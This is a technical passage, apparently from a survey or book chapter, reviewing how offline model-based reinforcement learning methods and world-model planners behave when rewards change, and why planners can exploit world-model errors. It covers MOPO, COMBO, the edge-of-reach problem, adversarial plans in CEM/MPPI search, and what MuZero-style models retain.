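MOPO builds on MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which starts from recorded states, simulates a few steps in the world model, and trains a policy and a value function on a mix of real and simulated steps. MOPO also subtracts a penalty from the simulated reward wherever the model's predictions seem uncertain. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) later tested the same tasks with a method that lowers the estimated values of simulated steps but leaves their rewards unchanged. For comparison, both papers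 tested SAC and CQL, which learn values from the recordings without a world model.

These are the average returns per episode:

| Method | World model | Penalty | Halfcheetah-jump | Ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | None | −3,588 | −966 |
| CQL | No | On values | 741 | 2,473 |
| MBPO | Yes | None | 2,971 | 13.6 |
| MOPO | Yes | On rewards | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| COMBO | Yes | On values | 5,309 | 2,777 |
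| Average recorded episode | | | −1,023 | 866.7 |
| Best recorded episode | | | 1,809 | 2,312 |

On ant-angle, MBPO earned far less than the average recorded run. Copying the old behaviour would have worked much better, because an ant that runs straight ahead is still rewarded for cos 30°, or 87%, of its speed. Adding the uncertainty penalty raised the return from 13.6 to 2,531, as one would expect if the unpenalized policy had exploited errors in the model.

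The cheetah results are less clear. MBPO's average beat the best recorded episode by more than a thousand points, so a new reward does not always make an unpenalized method fail. However, that average comes from only three training runs, with a standard deviation of 1,262. Yu and colleagues also ran MOPO six times with its penalty switched off, and those runs averaged −981 with a standard deviation of 5,625. The runs are too few and vary too much to show how well an unpenalized method typically does on this task.

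The penalty did not work for every reward swap. As the ant's target direction turned further, MOPO's score fell from 2,571 at 45 degrees to 841 at 60 degrees and −503 at 90 degrees. The 60-degree score was about the same as the average recording's, and at 90 degrees the best recorded episode had scored 839. The angle may be a poor measure of how far each task departs from the data, because the recordings scored higher at 45 degrees than at 30, which would be odd if the ant in them had run straight ahead.

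COMBO's third test used recordings of a robot arm from a door-opening task, relabelled to reward closing the door. COMBO closed the door in 98.3% of attempts, MOPO in 65.8% and CQL in 36.7%. About 5% of the recorded episodes already ended with the door closed, so the methods had some successful examples to learn from.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization*, made the jumping task harder by using recordings of random movement and penalizing unhealthy postures. MOPO's return fell from 4,412 on the ordinary task to −1,882. They attribute this to excessive caution, which kept the cheetah from running. Their method, ORPO, uses a separate policy to explore parts of the model where predictions are uncertain, then trains the final policy on those simulated steps with the usual penalties applied. It scored 4,868. A state can therefore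 be unfamiliar to the model and still be useful for learning, and a new reward that leads away from the data does not necessarily lead to large errors.

### Was the new reward to blame?

Nobody reported how MBPO performs on the same ant recordings with the original reward, so we can't tell whether the new reward caused the score of 13.6 or whether MBPO would have failed on these recordings anyway.

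MBPO fails on some data whose reward never changed. On a benchmark scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, it scored 4.9 with medium-quality recordings of the hopper, a one-legged robot, while imitating those recordings scored 29.0. On a mixture of medium and expert cheetah recordings, MBPO scored 9.7 and imitation 35.8. MBPO can therefore fail without a reward swap, and judging by the jumping cheetah, a swap does not always make it fail.

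One comparison in the MOPO paper suggests that the swap matters. On cheetah recordings with their original reward, MOPO earned 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it. On the jumping task, removing the penalty lowered the average from 4,017 to −981. Yu and colleagues attribute such differences to the greater generalization that the new tasks demand. But the two comparisons use different recordings as well as different rewards, and the second result has a very large spread.

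Results from the methods without a world model suggest that the trouble may instead lie in the value function, which all five methods learn. SAC had no model to exploit, yet it did worse than MBPO on both tasks. CQL also had no model, and it came within 3% of MOPO on ant-angle. On that task, only methods with a penalty succeeded, whether or not they used a world model.

Two details of the experiments make it even harder to blame the planner's choices. First, on the swapped tasks, MOPO used random actions in its simulated steps because they worked better than the policy's own. The policy therefore did not choose which parts of the model its training data came from, whereas a planner does when it searches. Second, MOPO's network predicts rewards as well as next states, so a wrong reward prediction could mislead the policy even where the predicted movement is right.

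In the COMBO paper, Yu and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimate behind MOPO's penalty predicted the model's true error poorly on both tasks. The penalty may therefore have helped so much for some reason other than tracking model error. However, on the jumping task, a version of MOPO that used the model's true error as its penalty earned 3,819, nearly as much as the standard version, so penalizing actual errors works too.

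### Failure with a perfect world model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the value-function explanation directly by replacing the learned world model with the true simulator. If model errors were the only problem, performance should have improved. They started from MOBILE, then the strongest method of MOPO's kind. Its penalty depends on the model's uncertainty, so with the true simulator the penalty is zero and MOBILE becomes the same procedure as any other method of this type. These are the scores for medium-quality recordings, on the same benchmark scale:

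| Body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The hopper and the walker failed even with perfect predictions because simulated rollouts are short and start only from recorded states. Suppose that the recordings cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, each move covers one position, and every rollout lasts five moves. A rollout can reach position 15 only on its last move, after starting at 10, so the learner never simulates an action from 15. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach.

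This matters because of how the learner updates its value function Q, which here rates actions as well as states:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The new value of an action is the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state s′, assuming the policy π chooses the next action. This is called bootstrapping, because one estimate is built from another. The learner uses the estimated value of position 15 to update position 14, but it never updates position 15 itself. If the network's estimate there happens to be 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the value of moving from 14 to 15 becomes about 990, the value of the move before it becomes about 980, and so on back to the recorded states. The policy then moves toward position 15, and no simulated step can correct the estimate there.

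In the benchmark runs, estimated values grew past 10 billion. Model errors could have caused this only if the model had predicted rewards of about 100 million per step, but its predicted rewards averaged less than 5 and were no higher than the true ones. Sims and colleagues got the same collapse in a simple two-dimensional environment with perfect dynamics, where the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values at just the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled in training, fixed the collapse completely. Their practical remedy, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. It worked with the true simulator on all three bodies.

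Longer rollouts help as well. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write the target for a rollout of H steps as a sum of two parts:

(r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H) + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H)

The estimated return combines rewards from the world model with a last term from the value function. With γ = 0.99, an error in the value function shrinks to 95% of its size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512. NEUBAY typically simulates 64 to 512 steps without any penalty, ending a rollout early if predictions from several copies of the model differ too much. It matched leading cautious methods on 33 datasets, while versions with short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation. Longer rollouts give model errors more time to build up, so the improvement suggests the value function was the larger problem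 on these benchmarks.

Neither study tested a swapped reward. The MOPO experiments used rollouts of 5 steps for the jumping cheetah and 25 for the turning ant, both short enough for edge-of-reach states to exist. A new reward might make the problem worse by sending the policy toward the edge of the recorded states more often. But Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are highly accurate on their benchmarks, so the edge-of-reach effect can dominate. A jumping cheetah visits less familiar states, where model errors may be larger, so those errors and the edge-of-reach effect could both have contributed.

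### Planners that have no value function

A planner that only adds up predicted rewards does not bootstrap, so the edge-of-reach problem cannot occur in it. It uses the first part of the formula from Ni and colleagues and omits the last term. PLDM and V-JEPA 2-AC plan this way. With an exact world model and reward, such a planner cannot overrate a plan, though it may still choose badly for other reasons.

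The MBPO result is therefore limited evidence about planning. If a policy fails on ant-angle because of its value function, that failure is not evidence that a CEM planner with the same world model would fail there.

The problem returns if a planner scores its last predicted state with a value function trained on short simulated rollouts. After a reward swap, an engineer may well train the new value function this way, since the old recordings are the only real data available. The planner could then fail even if its world model is accurate in every state the new reward leads to.

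### The missing control

To test whether a new reward leads a planner to where its model is wrong, an experimenter should keep the recordings, the trained model and the planner fixed, change the reward, and measure the model's error along the plans chosen under each reward. The planner should have no value function.

Several studies have partly tested this. The closest appears to be *Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026), which taught an 11.5-ton excavator to move its arm along a path using three different rewards. The first requires the arm to keep to a schedule, the second drops the schedule but caps the pace, and the third also rewards going faster wherever the arm stays accurate. The study froze the model learned under each reward and ran it under all three with the same MPPI planner, which has no value function. The choice of model made only a modest difference. However,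 all three rewards favour staying close to the same kind of path, so swapping them does little to push the planner toward unfamiliar movements.

The walker experiment crossed its models and rewards in a similar way, and it shows why a comparison with the true simulator isn't enough to measure the effect of a swap. On the running task, planning with the model learned from standing data scored about a third lower than planning with the true simulator. But planning with the model learned from running data also scored 21% lower, so most of the shortfall would have occurred without a swap.

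Zhai and colleagues compared predicted and true returns under two rewards, using the same set of cheetah recordings. One reward included a bonus for entering states where the model was uncertain, and the other included a penalty. The policy trained with the bonus had a higher predicted return and a larger estimated model error, but about the same true return. A reward that leads a policy into uncertain states can therefore widen the gap between predicted and true returns. However, the bonus rewarded uncertainty directly, which an ordinary new goal does not do, and the researchers trained policies instead of using a planner.

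A new reward can also make a model's errors harmful without leading the planner anywhere less familiar. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, show this in a grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added random noise to the world model's predictions of particular details, such as a colour. This noise is harmless in a task where the colour means nothing, but it matters in one where the colour determines which of two goals is safe and which is a hazard. The ranking of models changed with the task even though their total errors were equal. The researchers chose where to put the errors, so the planner did not have to find them.

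A full control would combine these designs:

1. Record the same amount of data from agents trained for reward A and for reward B, and train several copies of the world model on each dataset.
2. Freeze each model and run it under both rewards, with the same starting states, planning horizon and search budget.
3. Execute each chosen plan in full, without replanning, and record its predicted return, its true return and the error in each predicted state.
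4. Run the same planner with the true simulator. This shows how hard each reward is and supplies a good plan for comparison, which the experimenter then also runs through the learned model.

State errors are important because returns under two rewards may have different units. A jump bonus of 15 per metre enlarges every error in height, even if the predicted heights are no worse than before. Together, the measurements could distinguish four causes of a bad result:

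| Finding under the new reward | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The model overrates the chosen plan because of large state errors, but predicts the good plan correctly | The search exploited the model |
| The model makes large errors on the good plan and underrates it | The data lack what the new goal requires |
| State errors are no larger than under the old reward, but the gap in return is | The new reward gives weight to errors that the old one ignored |
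| The model predicts both plans correctly and ranks the good one higher | The search missed the good plan |

Only the first finding would show that the new reward pushes the planner toward model errors, and only if those errors were larger or more frequent than under the old reward. The causes can also occur together. If the data lack the states that a new goal requires, the model may both underrate the good plan and overrate a bad one.

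Adding a third dataset, collected by exploring without a task, would help test whether broader coverage removes the effect. *World Action Planner* (2026) gives a guarantee for tasks that differ only in reward. As in the guarantee from Jin and colleagues, the learner can choose how it explores. The MOPO and COMBO experiments had to use data an agent had recorded while pursuing the old goal.

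## Does searching longer make plans better or worse?

A longer search can make plans better or worse. It nearly always finds plans with a lower predicted cost, but those plans work better only if the world model is accurate about them. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, searching further made the planner fail at least 14% of the problems it had already solved.

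All these planners work toward goal images, so each problem gives the same frozen model a new reward. But the goals come from the models' standard evaluations. The results therefore show that planners exploit these models, but not whether unusual goals make the exploitation worse.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

Tian and colleagues ran one search per problem and executed the plan after every iteration, not just the last, always from the same starting state. They used DINO-WM on Wall, its two-room task, and LeWM on TwoRoom and on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. CEM drew 300 plans of 25 actions in each of 30 iterations. For each executed plan, they compared the predicted cost with the true cost, which is the same distance to the goal image calculated from the frame the simulator reached.

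| Task | Success at the best iteration | After 30 iterations | With a budget of 60 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 28% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 75% |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 iterations. Over the full search, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks, while the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. Drawing three times as many plans per iteration did not help significantly either.

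Tian and colleagues summarize each planner by its adversarial rate: of the problems it solves at some iteration, the share that its final plan fails. On Wall, CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52%). The rate counts losses without subtracting later gains. On Cube the rate was 16%, although success fell only four points from its peak, because the search was solving some problems while it lost others.

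| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
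| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Push-T | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| Push-T | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Researchers had seen signs of this before. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) called planning an adversarial attack on the agent's own model and warned that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model's errors. In their example, a planner tried to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor by adjusting three valves. After 10,000 steps of gradient-based search, the plan switched the valves abruptly and broke the pressure limit, although the model had learned from about half a million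 steps of operation. Pham and Bera (2026), who proposed the planning method LEAP, similarly warned that a planner using a latent world model can lower its predicted cost while leaving the data distribution. Neither paper measured how often a search replaces a working plan with a failing one.

In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied how many times the planner could update its plan for a single decision in Push-T. With 4, 8 and 12 updates, it succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 trials. Both drops came from the same scene, so this is weak evidence that longer searches make plans worse.

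### Why some planners keep their good plans

Tian and colleagues traced the cause of the failures only on Wall, where the training data contain a mistake. In the video frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how much an action changes the agent's position. The failing plans exploited this error with actions that were too large.

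Fine-tuning DINO-WM on corrected positions raised CEM's success from 39% to 82% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning with the original positions reached only 42% on a subset of 50 problems, so the correction, not the extra training, explains the improvement. The model's validation loss had looked normal throughout.

Nobody has found a comparable fault behind the losses on Cube and Reacher, or fully explained why the other six combinations are sound. The best available clue is the size of the model's errors on the plans being compared. Jia and colleagues kept the Push-T task and the CEM planner fixed and made DINO-WM's predictor less accurate by storing its numbers with fewer bits. At full precision, the model ranked a plan CEM had tried above a known solution in 22% of CEM's failures. This rose to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. So a planner that is sound on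 a task can become unsound when only the model gets worse.

Jia and colleagues also gave CEM four times as many candidates per iteration. With DINO-WM on Push-T, successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96. On the Metaworld robot-arm tasks, where the model's errors are larger, successes went from 45 to 43 of 112, even though the larger search nearly always found plans with a lower predicted cost. JEPA-WM improved from 27 to 34 on those tasks, which could be chance.

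A model's ranking of plans also tends to get less reliable as the search narrows. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured this for LeWM on Push-T in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*. The rank correlation between predicted and true costs was 0.40 among random plans, 0.23 halfway through the search and 0.04 among the final best plans. This does little harm if the remaining plans are all about equally good, and LeWM lost only 8% of its solved problems on Push-T in the tests by Tian and colleagues. The loss of reliability did matter on Wall, where 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% at iteration 20.

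Average prediction error is again an imperfect guide to CEM's adversarial rate. Recalculating some normalization statistics in LeWM's TwoRoom model cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

Changing how a planner samples actions can also improve its plans without a longer search. DINO-WM reads actions in blocks of five, and in its Push-T training data the five actions in a block are usually similar. The standard CEM draws each action independently, so the five tend to cancel out and most sampled plans barely move the agent. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) drew one action per block and repeated it five times, with the same model and search budget. On Wall, DINO-WM's failures fell from 13 to 2 in 150 episodes. Across three models and three tasks, failures fell from 135 to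 61 in 1,188 episodes.

Jia and colleagues likewise found that in 19 of 25 Wall failures, DINO-WM rated a scripted route through the door above the best plan in CEM's final round. These findings and the high adversarial rates on Wall can both be true, because a model can rate a bad plan above an earlier good one and still rate a third plan, which the search never tried, above both. Yin and colleagues also used the standard Wall settings, which stop each search after 10 iterations, just before success starts to decline.

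Repeating actions hurt a planner that executes its single best-scoring plan instead of averaging the best plans, as CEM does. With JEPA-WM on Push-T, that planner's successes fell from 52 to 34 of 96 tasks. Yin and colleagues examined 24 of these tasks and found that 35.4% of the planner's five-action movements were larger than any in the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM with repeated actions. Averaging evidently keeps CEM's movements closer to those in the training data, though the results on Wall show that averaging alone is not enough.

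### Why the model does not flag a bad plan

A planner could reject failing plans if they were measurably unusual under the model. Tian and colleagues tested this on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. They measured how well a score separated later plans that still worked from those that had turned adversarial, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance.

The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. A common test for out-of-distribution inputs, the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example, scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other such tests scored 0.56 and 0.63.

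These scores are based on the predicted future, which the planner has already optimized to look like the goal. Since the goal is an ordinary image, a prediction that resembles it looks ordinary too, even when the model is wrong that the planned actions lead there. In all but one case on Wall and in 95% of cases on Cube, the predicted end of an adversarial plan was as close to the training data as a real frame is.

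The actions themselves reveal a little more. On Wall, the share of actions outside the training range scored 0.63, but on Cube neither of the two action scores exceeded 0.56. An obvious remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range found in the training data:

| Task | Success without clipping | Success with clipping | Adversarial rate without clipping | Adversarial rate with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
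| Wall | 39% | 52% | 52% | 37% |
| Cube | 64% | 61% | 16% | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 70% | 7% | 1% |

Clipping helped on Wall, where the plans exploited oversized actions. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicts, and limits on single actions can't exclude such sequences.

### Reading the actions back

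The actions in a plan can be used to check the end state they supposedly lead to. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) does this with an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the states before and after it. The network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty for any mismatch with the planned actions. Seo and colleagues report better planning across four world models and six tasks.

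Tian and colleagues adapted the idea to models that predict one state per block of five actions. Suppose a robot moves one metre east in each of five actions, or five metres in the first and none in the rest. Both plans end in the same place, so the robot's plan can't be determined from the states before and after the block. A network trained to predict the individual actions from those states would output something like an average, say one metre each. For the second plan, its squared error would be 4² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 20, even though the plan is consistent with the model's predicted state. The network can, however, recover the sum of the actions, which is five metres in both cases.

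Their method, the round-trip check, therefore compares sums:

1. Before planning, a small network learns from the world model's own training data to infer the summed action of a block from the encoded frames at its two ends.
2. During the search, the world model predicts the states of each candidate plan as usual.
3. The network infers a summed action from every pair of consecutive predicted states.
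4. The planner squares the difference between each inferred sum and the planned one, and averages over the blocks. This gives the mismatch r.
5. The planner ranks the candidates by predicted cost + β × (σ_cost / σ_r) × r.

Here σ_cost and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and of r among the current candidates, used to put the two on the same scale. The experimenters chose the weight β using about 50 separate problems per task. The world model needs no retraining, and planning took 0.2% to 3.1% longer on Wall and Cube.

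With CEM on Wall, the check raised success from 39% to 76% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Stopping the search at its best iteration would have given only 56%. The table compares the check with a penalty on single actions, which uses ACID's target and weights but the same small network as the round-trip check, so it is not a full test of ACID:

| Task | CEM alone | Single actions read back | Summed actions read back |
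|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 64% | 76% |
| Cube | 64% | 71% | 79% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 78% | 81% |

The round-trip check improved all seven planners with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. Success rose most for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, where joint torques do not simply add up within a block, it rose only from 37% to 41%. The check did not significantly improve any of the six sound combinations, and success fell in some of them, such as from 67% to 52% with JEPA-WM on Push-T. Measuring a planner's adversarial rate before adding the check therefore makes sense.

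The check works only if the mismatch between a plan and its prediction is larger for a bad plan than for a good one, by enough to outweigh the better score the model wrongly gives the bad plan. It could miss an error like the hole in the wall from the two-room example. If the model predicts that a three-metre move east carries the robot three metres east through the wall, the network may well infer a three-metre move, which matches the plan. The network is also learned, so a search can exploit its errors. When the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on Wall but did not fall on Cube.

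### How much replanning hides

Most benchmarks let the robot replan, which on Wall hides most of the failures of CEM's first plans and nearly all of the benefit of the round-trip check. With searches of 10 iterations, CEM's first plan solved 54% of the problems, and replanning once from wherever the agent had ended up raised the total to 88%. With the check added, the first plan solved 66%, and replanning raised the total to 89%.

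On Cube, replanning hides much less. It raised CEM's success from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%. TwoRoom lies in between, with 77% success for a single plan, 85% with replanning and 87% with the check as well.

Yin and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. With the standard CEM, 179 of 600 navigation episodes had failed after the first plan, but only 33 had after the third. On Push-T, with one of the same models, two more plans reduced failures only from 23 to 19 of 150 episodes.

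Replanning can also make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues point out that if each search starts from the previous plan, the planner in effect runs more iterations on every action. They tested this on the simulated cheetah, replanning after every action. CEM reached an average return of about 11,000, while a gradient-based planner using the same learned models drove the simulator into unstable states and failed completely.

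## Does the training objective leave a goal in the model?

The training objective can leave a goal in the model. A model trained to predict reward and value only has to represent what that reward depends on. If two states matter equally under that reward, the model may treat them as one, and a planner using the model then can't tell them apart under a new reward. It is less certain how much trained networks discard in practice. Few experiments have changed the reward of such a model, and many of the failures in those that did are explained by an out-of-date reward predictor.

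### Value equivalence

A planner with one fixed reward does not need a model that predicts every pixel. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, study models that capture only what matters for value. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow it. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

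new v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ]

The average is over the actions a that π might take in s and the next states s′ that might result. It can be computed with the real environment's rewards and next states or with those a model predicts. The model is value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions if the two results agree for every policy and function in those sets.

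Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, and only a perfect model qualifies when they include all policies and all functions. Grimm and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, proper value equivalence, which only requires the model to give each policy in the set its true value function. Many imperfect models meet this condition even for the set of all policies, because they can predict anything about features that never affect value, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in such a model is also the best in the real environment.

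That guarantee holds for one reward function. A new reward gives the policies new value functions, and the definition doesn't require the model to get those right.

### Two corners that become one

Suppose the robot from the two-room example stands in the doorway. It can move to the north or south corner of the far room, where it then stays. The north corner has a charger, but the old reward is 1 for every step in the far room, whichever corner the robot is in. With γ = 0.9, either corner is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A model that merges the corners into a single state, "far room", also gives both moves a value of 10, so it is value equivalent for this reward.

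The new reward pays 1 for every step at the charger and nothing elsewhere:

| Move | True value, old reward | Model's value, old reward | True value, new reward | Model's value, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 10 | 10 | x |
| South | 10 | 10 | 0 | x |

The value of x is the same for both moves because both lead to the same predicted state. If someone trains a new reward predictor on equal numbers of relabelled examples from each corner, it will learn the average reward of 0.5, and x will be 5, so the planner can only guess which move to make.

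The tie remains however many plans the planner tries. Replanning will not break it either if the encoder gives images of the two corners the same features. An engineer could reward the move "north" directly, but would then be supplying the knowledge that the model was supposed to provide.

Value equivalence allows this merger but doesn't require it. A trained network might still represent the corners separately, perhaps because their images look different, so finding out whether it merges them takes experiments.

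### What MuZero learns

MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system with a model of this kind. Its encoder turns an observation into a latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state and the reward for a given action, and another network predicts the value of a latent state and a policy prior, which is a guess about good actions. Training runs the model for K steps along a recorded sequence of actions and adds up three errors at each step:

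loss = sum over K steps of [ reward error + policy error + value error ]

- The reward error compares the predicted reward with the real one.
- The policy error compares the policy prior with how often MuZero's tree search chose each action.
- The value error compares the predicted value with r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv, where v is the search's own estimate of the value n steps later.

No term in MuZero's loss compares a predicted latent state with a later observation. The loss trains the model to predict rewards, values and the search's choices, and all three targets depend on the old reward. The search's choices depend on it because the search was maximizing that reward. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces an upper limit on the model's error in proper value equivalence.

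He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how close trained models come to that ideal. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total the sequence actually earned.

When the actions came from the agent's current policy, which also collects its training data, the model's error was near zero over very short horizons but grew over 5 to 10 steps. Jinke He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences that the current policy was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate estimates for the better policies that the same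 agents learned later.

MuZero can play well despite such errors. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that its predictions become less accurate over longer simulations but that planning corrects for this. The policy prior is part of the explanation. At each step of a simulation, the tree search picks the action with the highest value of

Q(z, a) + c × π(a | z) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(z, a) is the estimated value of action a in latent state z, and π(a | z) is the probability the prior assigns to it. N is the number of times the search has visited z, N(a) is the number of times it has tried a there, and c changes slowly. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has tried less. If the search has tried two actions equally often, and the prior assigns them probabilities of 50% and 1%, the first gets a bonus 50 times as large.

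To test the model without this guidance, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true simulator. When they restored the prior, the search did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole they also found that the simulated sequences had smaller errors with the prior than without it. Besides saving time, the prior therefore keeps the search where the model is more accurate.

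These experiments kept the original reward, but they suggest that swapping MuZero's reward would create the same dilemma as swapping Dream-MPC's. Keeping the old prior would steer the search toward the old goal, but removing it would let the search enter parts of the model that were too inaccurate even for the old task.

### From reward-shaped to reconstruction-based

Other world models depend less on the reward. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2, which control simulated robots, combine MPC with a learned value function and a policy prior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified version of their training objective, with three squared errors:

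(predicted reward − real reward)² + (predicted value − value target)² + ‖predicted next features − encoded next features‖²

The last term, consistency, works like PLDM's prediction loss. By itself, it would let the encoder give every observation the same features, or merge the two corners. Predicting reward and value helps prevent total collapse, so the old reward influences which differences the encoder preserves.

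TD-MPC2 has no decoder to turn its features back into an image. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) gives the usual justification for leaving it out, which is that many elements of an observation are irrelevant to control. But an element that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another.

Dreamer and PlaNet do have a decoder. Merging the two corners would make their reconstructed images worse, so training discourages it, though only weakly if the difference covers a few pixels. Tamassia and colleagues describe the features of MuZero and TD-MPC as fully dependent on the training reward and Dreamer's as partly dependent. LeWM belongs at the far end of the scale:

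| Model | What it learns to predict | Influence of the old reward on its features |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value and the search's choices | Full |
| TD-MPC, TD-MPC2 | Reward, value and its own next features | Full, according to Tamassia and colleagues |
| PlaNet, Dreamer | Images and reward | Partial |
| LeWM | Its own next features | None through the objective, though its recordings may favour a goal |

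Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared three of these models on simple control tasks. They ran each model forward along recorded random actions, without showing it any new observations. They then compared its predicted features with those the encoder computed from what really happened. A score of 100% means a perfect match. These are the scores after ten steps on a cart-pole task, for models trained on images and for models given the true positions and speeds:

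| Model | Trained on images | Trained on positions and speeds |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 29.6% | 97.4% |
| DreamerV3 | 63.8% | 95.2% |
| LeWM | 96.7% | 100.0% |

With images, the models that depend more on reward predict less accurately. But TD-MPC2 learned accurate dynamics when it did not have to work out the state from images (second column), so predicting reward and value does not by itself make the dynamics inaccurate. Much of its trouble with images came from speed, which a single image does not show. When the experimenters added the true speeds to the images, its score rose to 80.8%.

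Accurate dynamics did not guarantee success either. LeWM trained on images earned a reward of 151 on this task, compared with 757 when it had the true state. Swinging up the pole takes much longer than ten steps, and LeWM has no value function to estimate the reward beyond them.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed TD-MPC2's reward predictor, value function and policy prior, and planned with its frozen dynamics alone. A reward swap would also require replacing those three parts. Where the dynamics were accurate, the planner did as well as the complete agent. Performance dropped sharply with the image-trained models of the pendulum and the cart-pole, so the removed parts had been compensating for poor dynamics. The experiment tested what would be left for a new reward to use, but it didn't test a swap because the task stayed the same.

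Prediction scores cannot show whether a model has merged states. The model that merges the two corners would score 100%, because it always predicts "far room" correctly. So the experimenters also trained small networks to read the true positions and speeds from each model's features. The errors were mostly 0% to 7% of those of a control trained on shuffled answers for positions, and 3% to 22% for speeds. The reward-trained models had kept most of the information about position. However, swinging up a pole or reaching a target depends on nearly every position and speed, so there was little information that training could discard.

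Tamassia and colleagues changed the reward in five environments. DreamerV3 adapted in one of them, and only when the whole world model kept learning. With the world model frozen, it adapted in none. The frozen features may have lacked what the new goal required, so the cause of these failures is hard to identify.

The paper's own model, which predicts rewards from properties such as coordinates, did much better than DreamerV3, however. It has the same kind of latent dynamics and was trained on the same original reward. Even without labels for those properties, it adapted to the new reward in four of the five environments with its dynamics frozen. Features trained partly on an old reward can therefore support a new one, and some of DreamerV3's failures probably have another cause.

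### A reward that changes in one place

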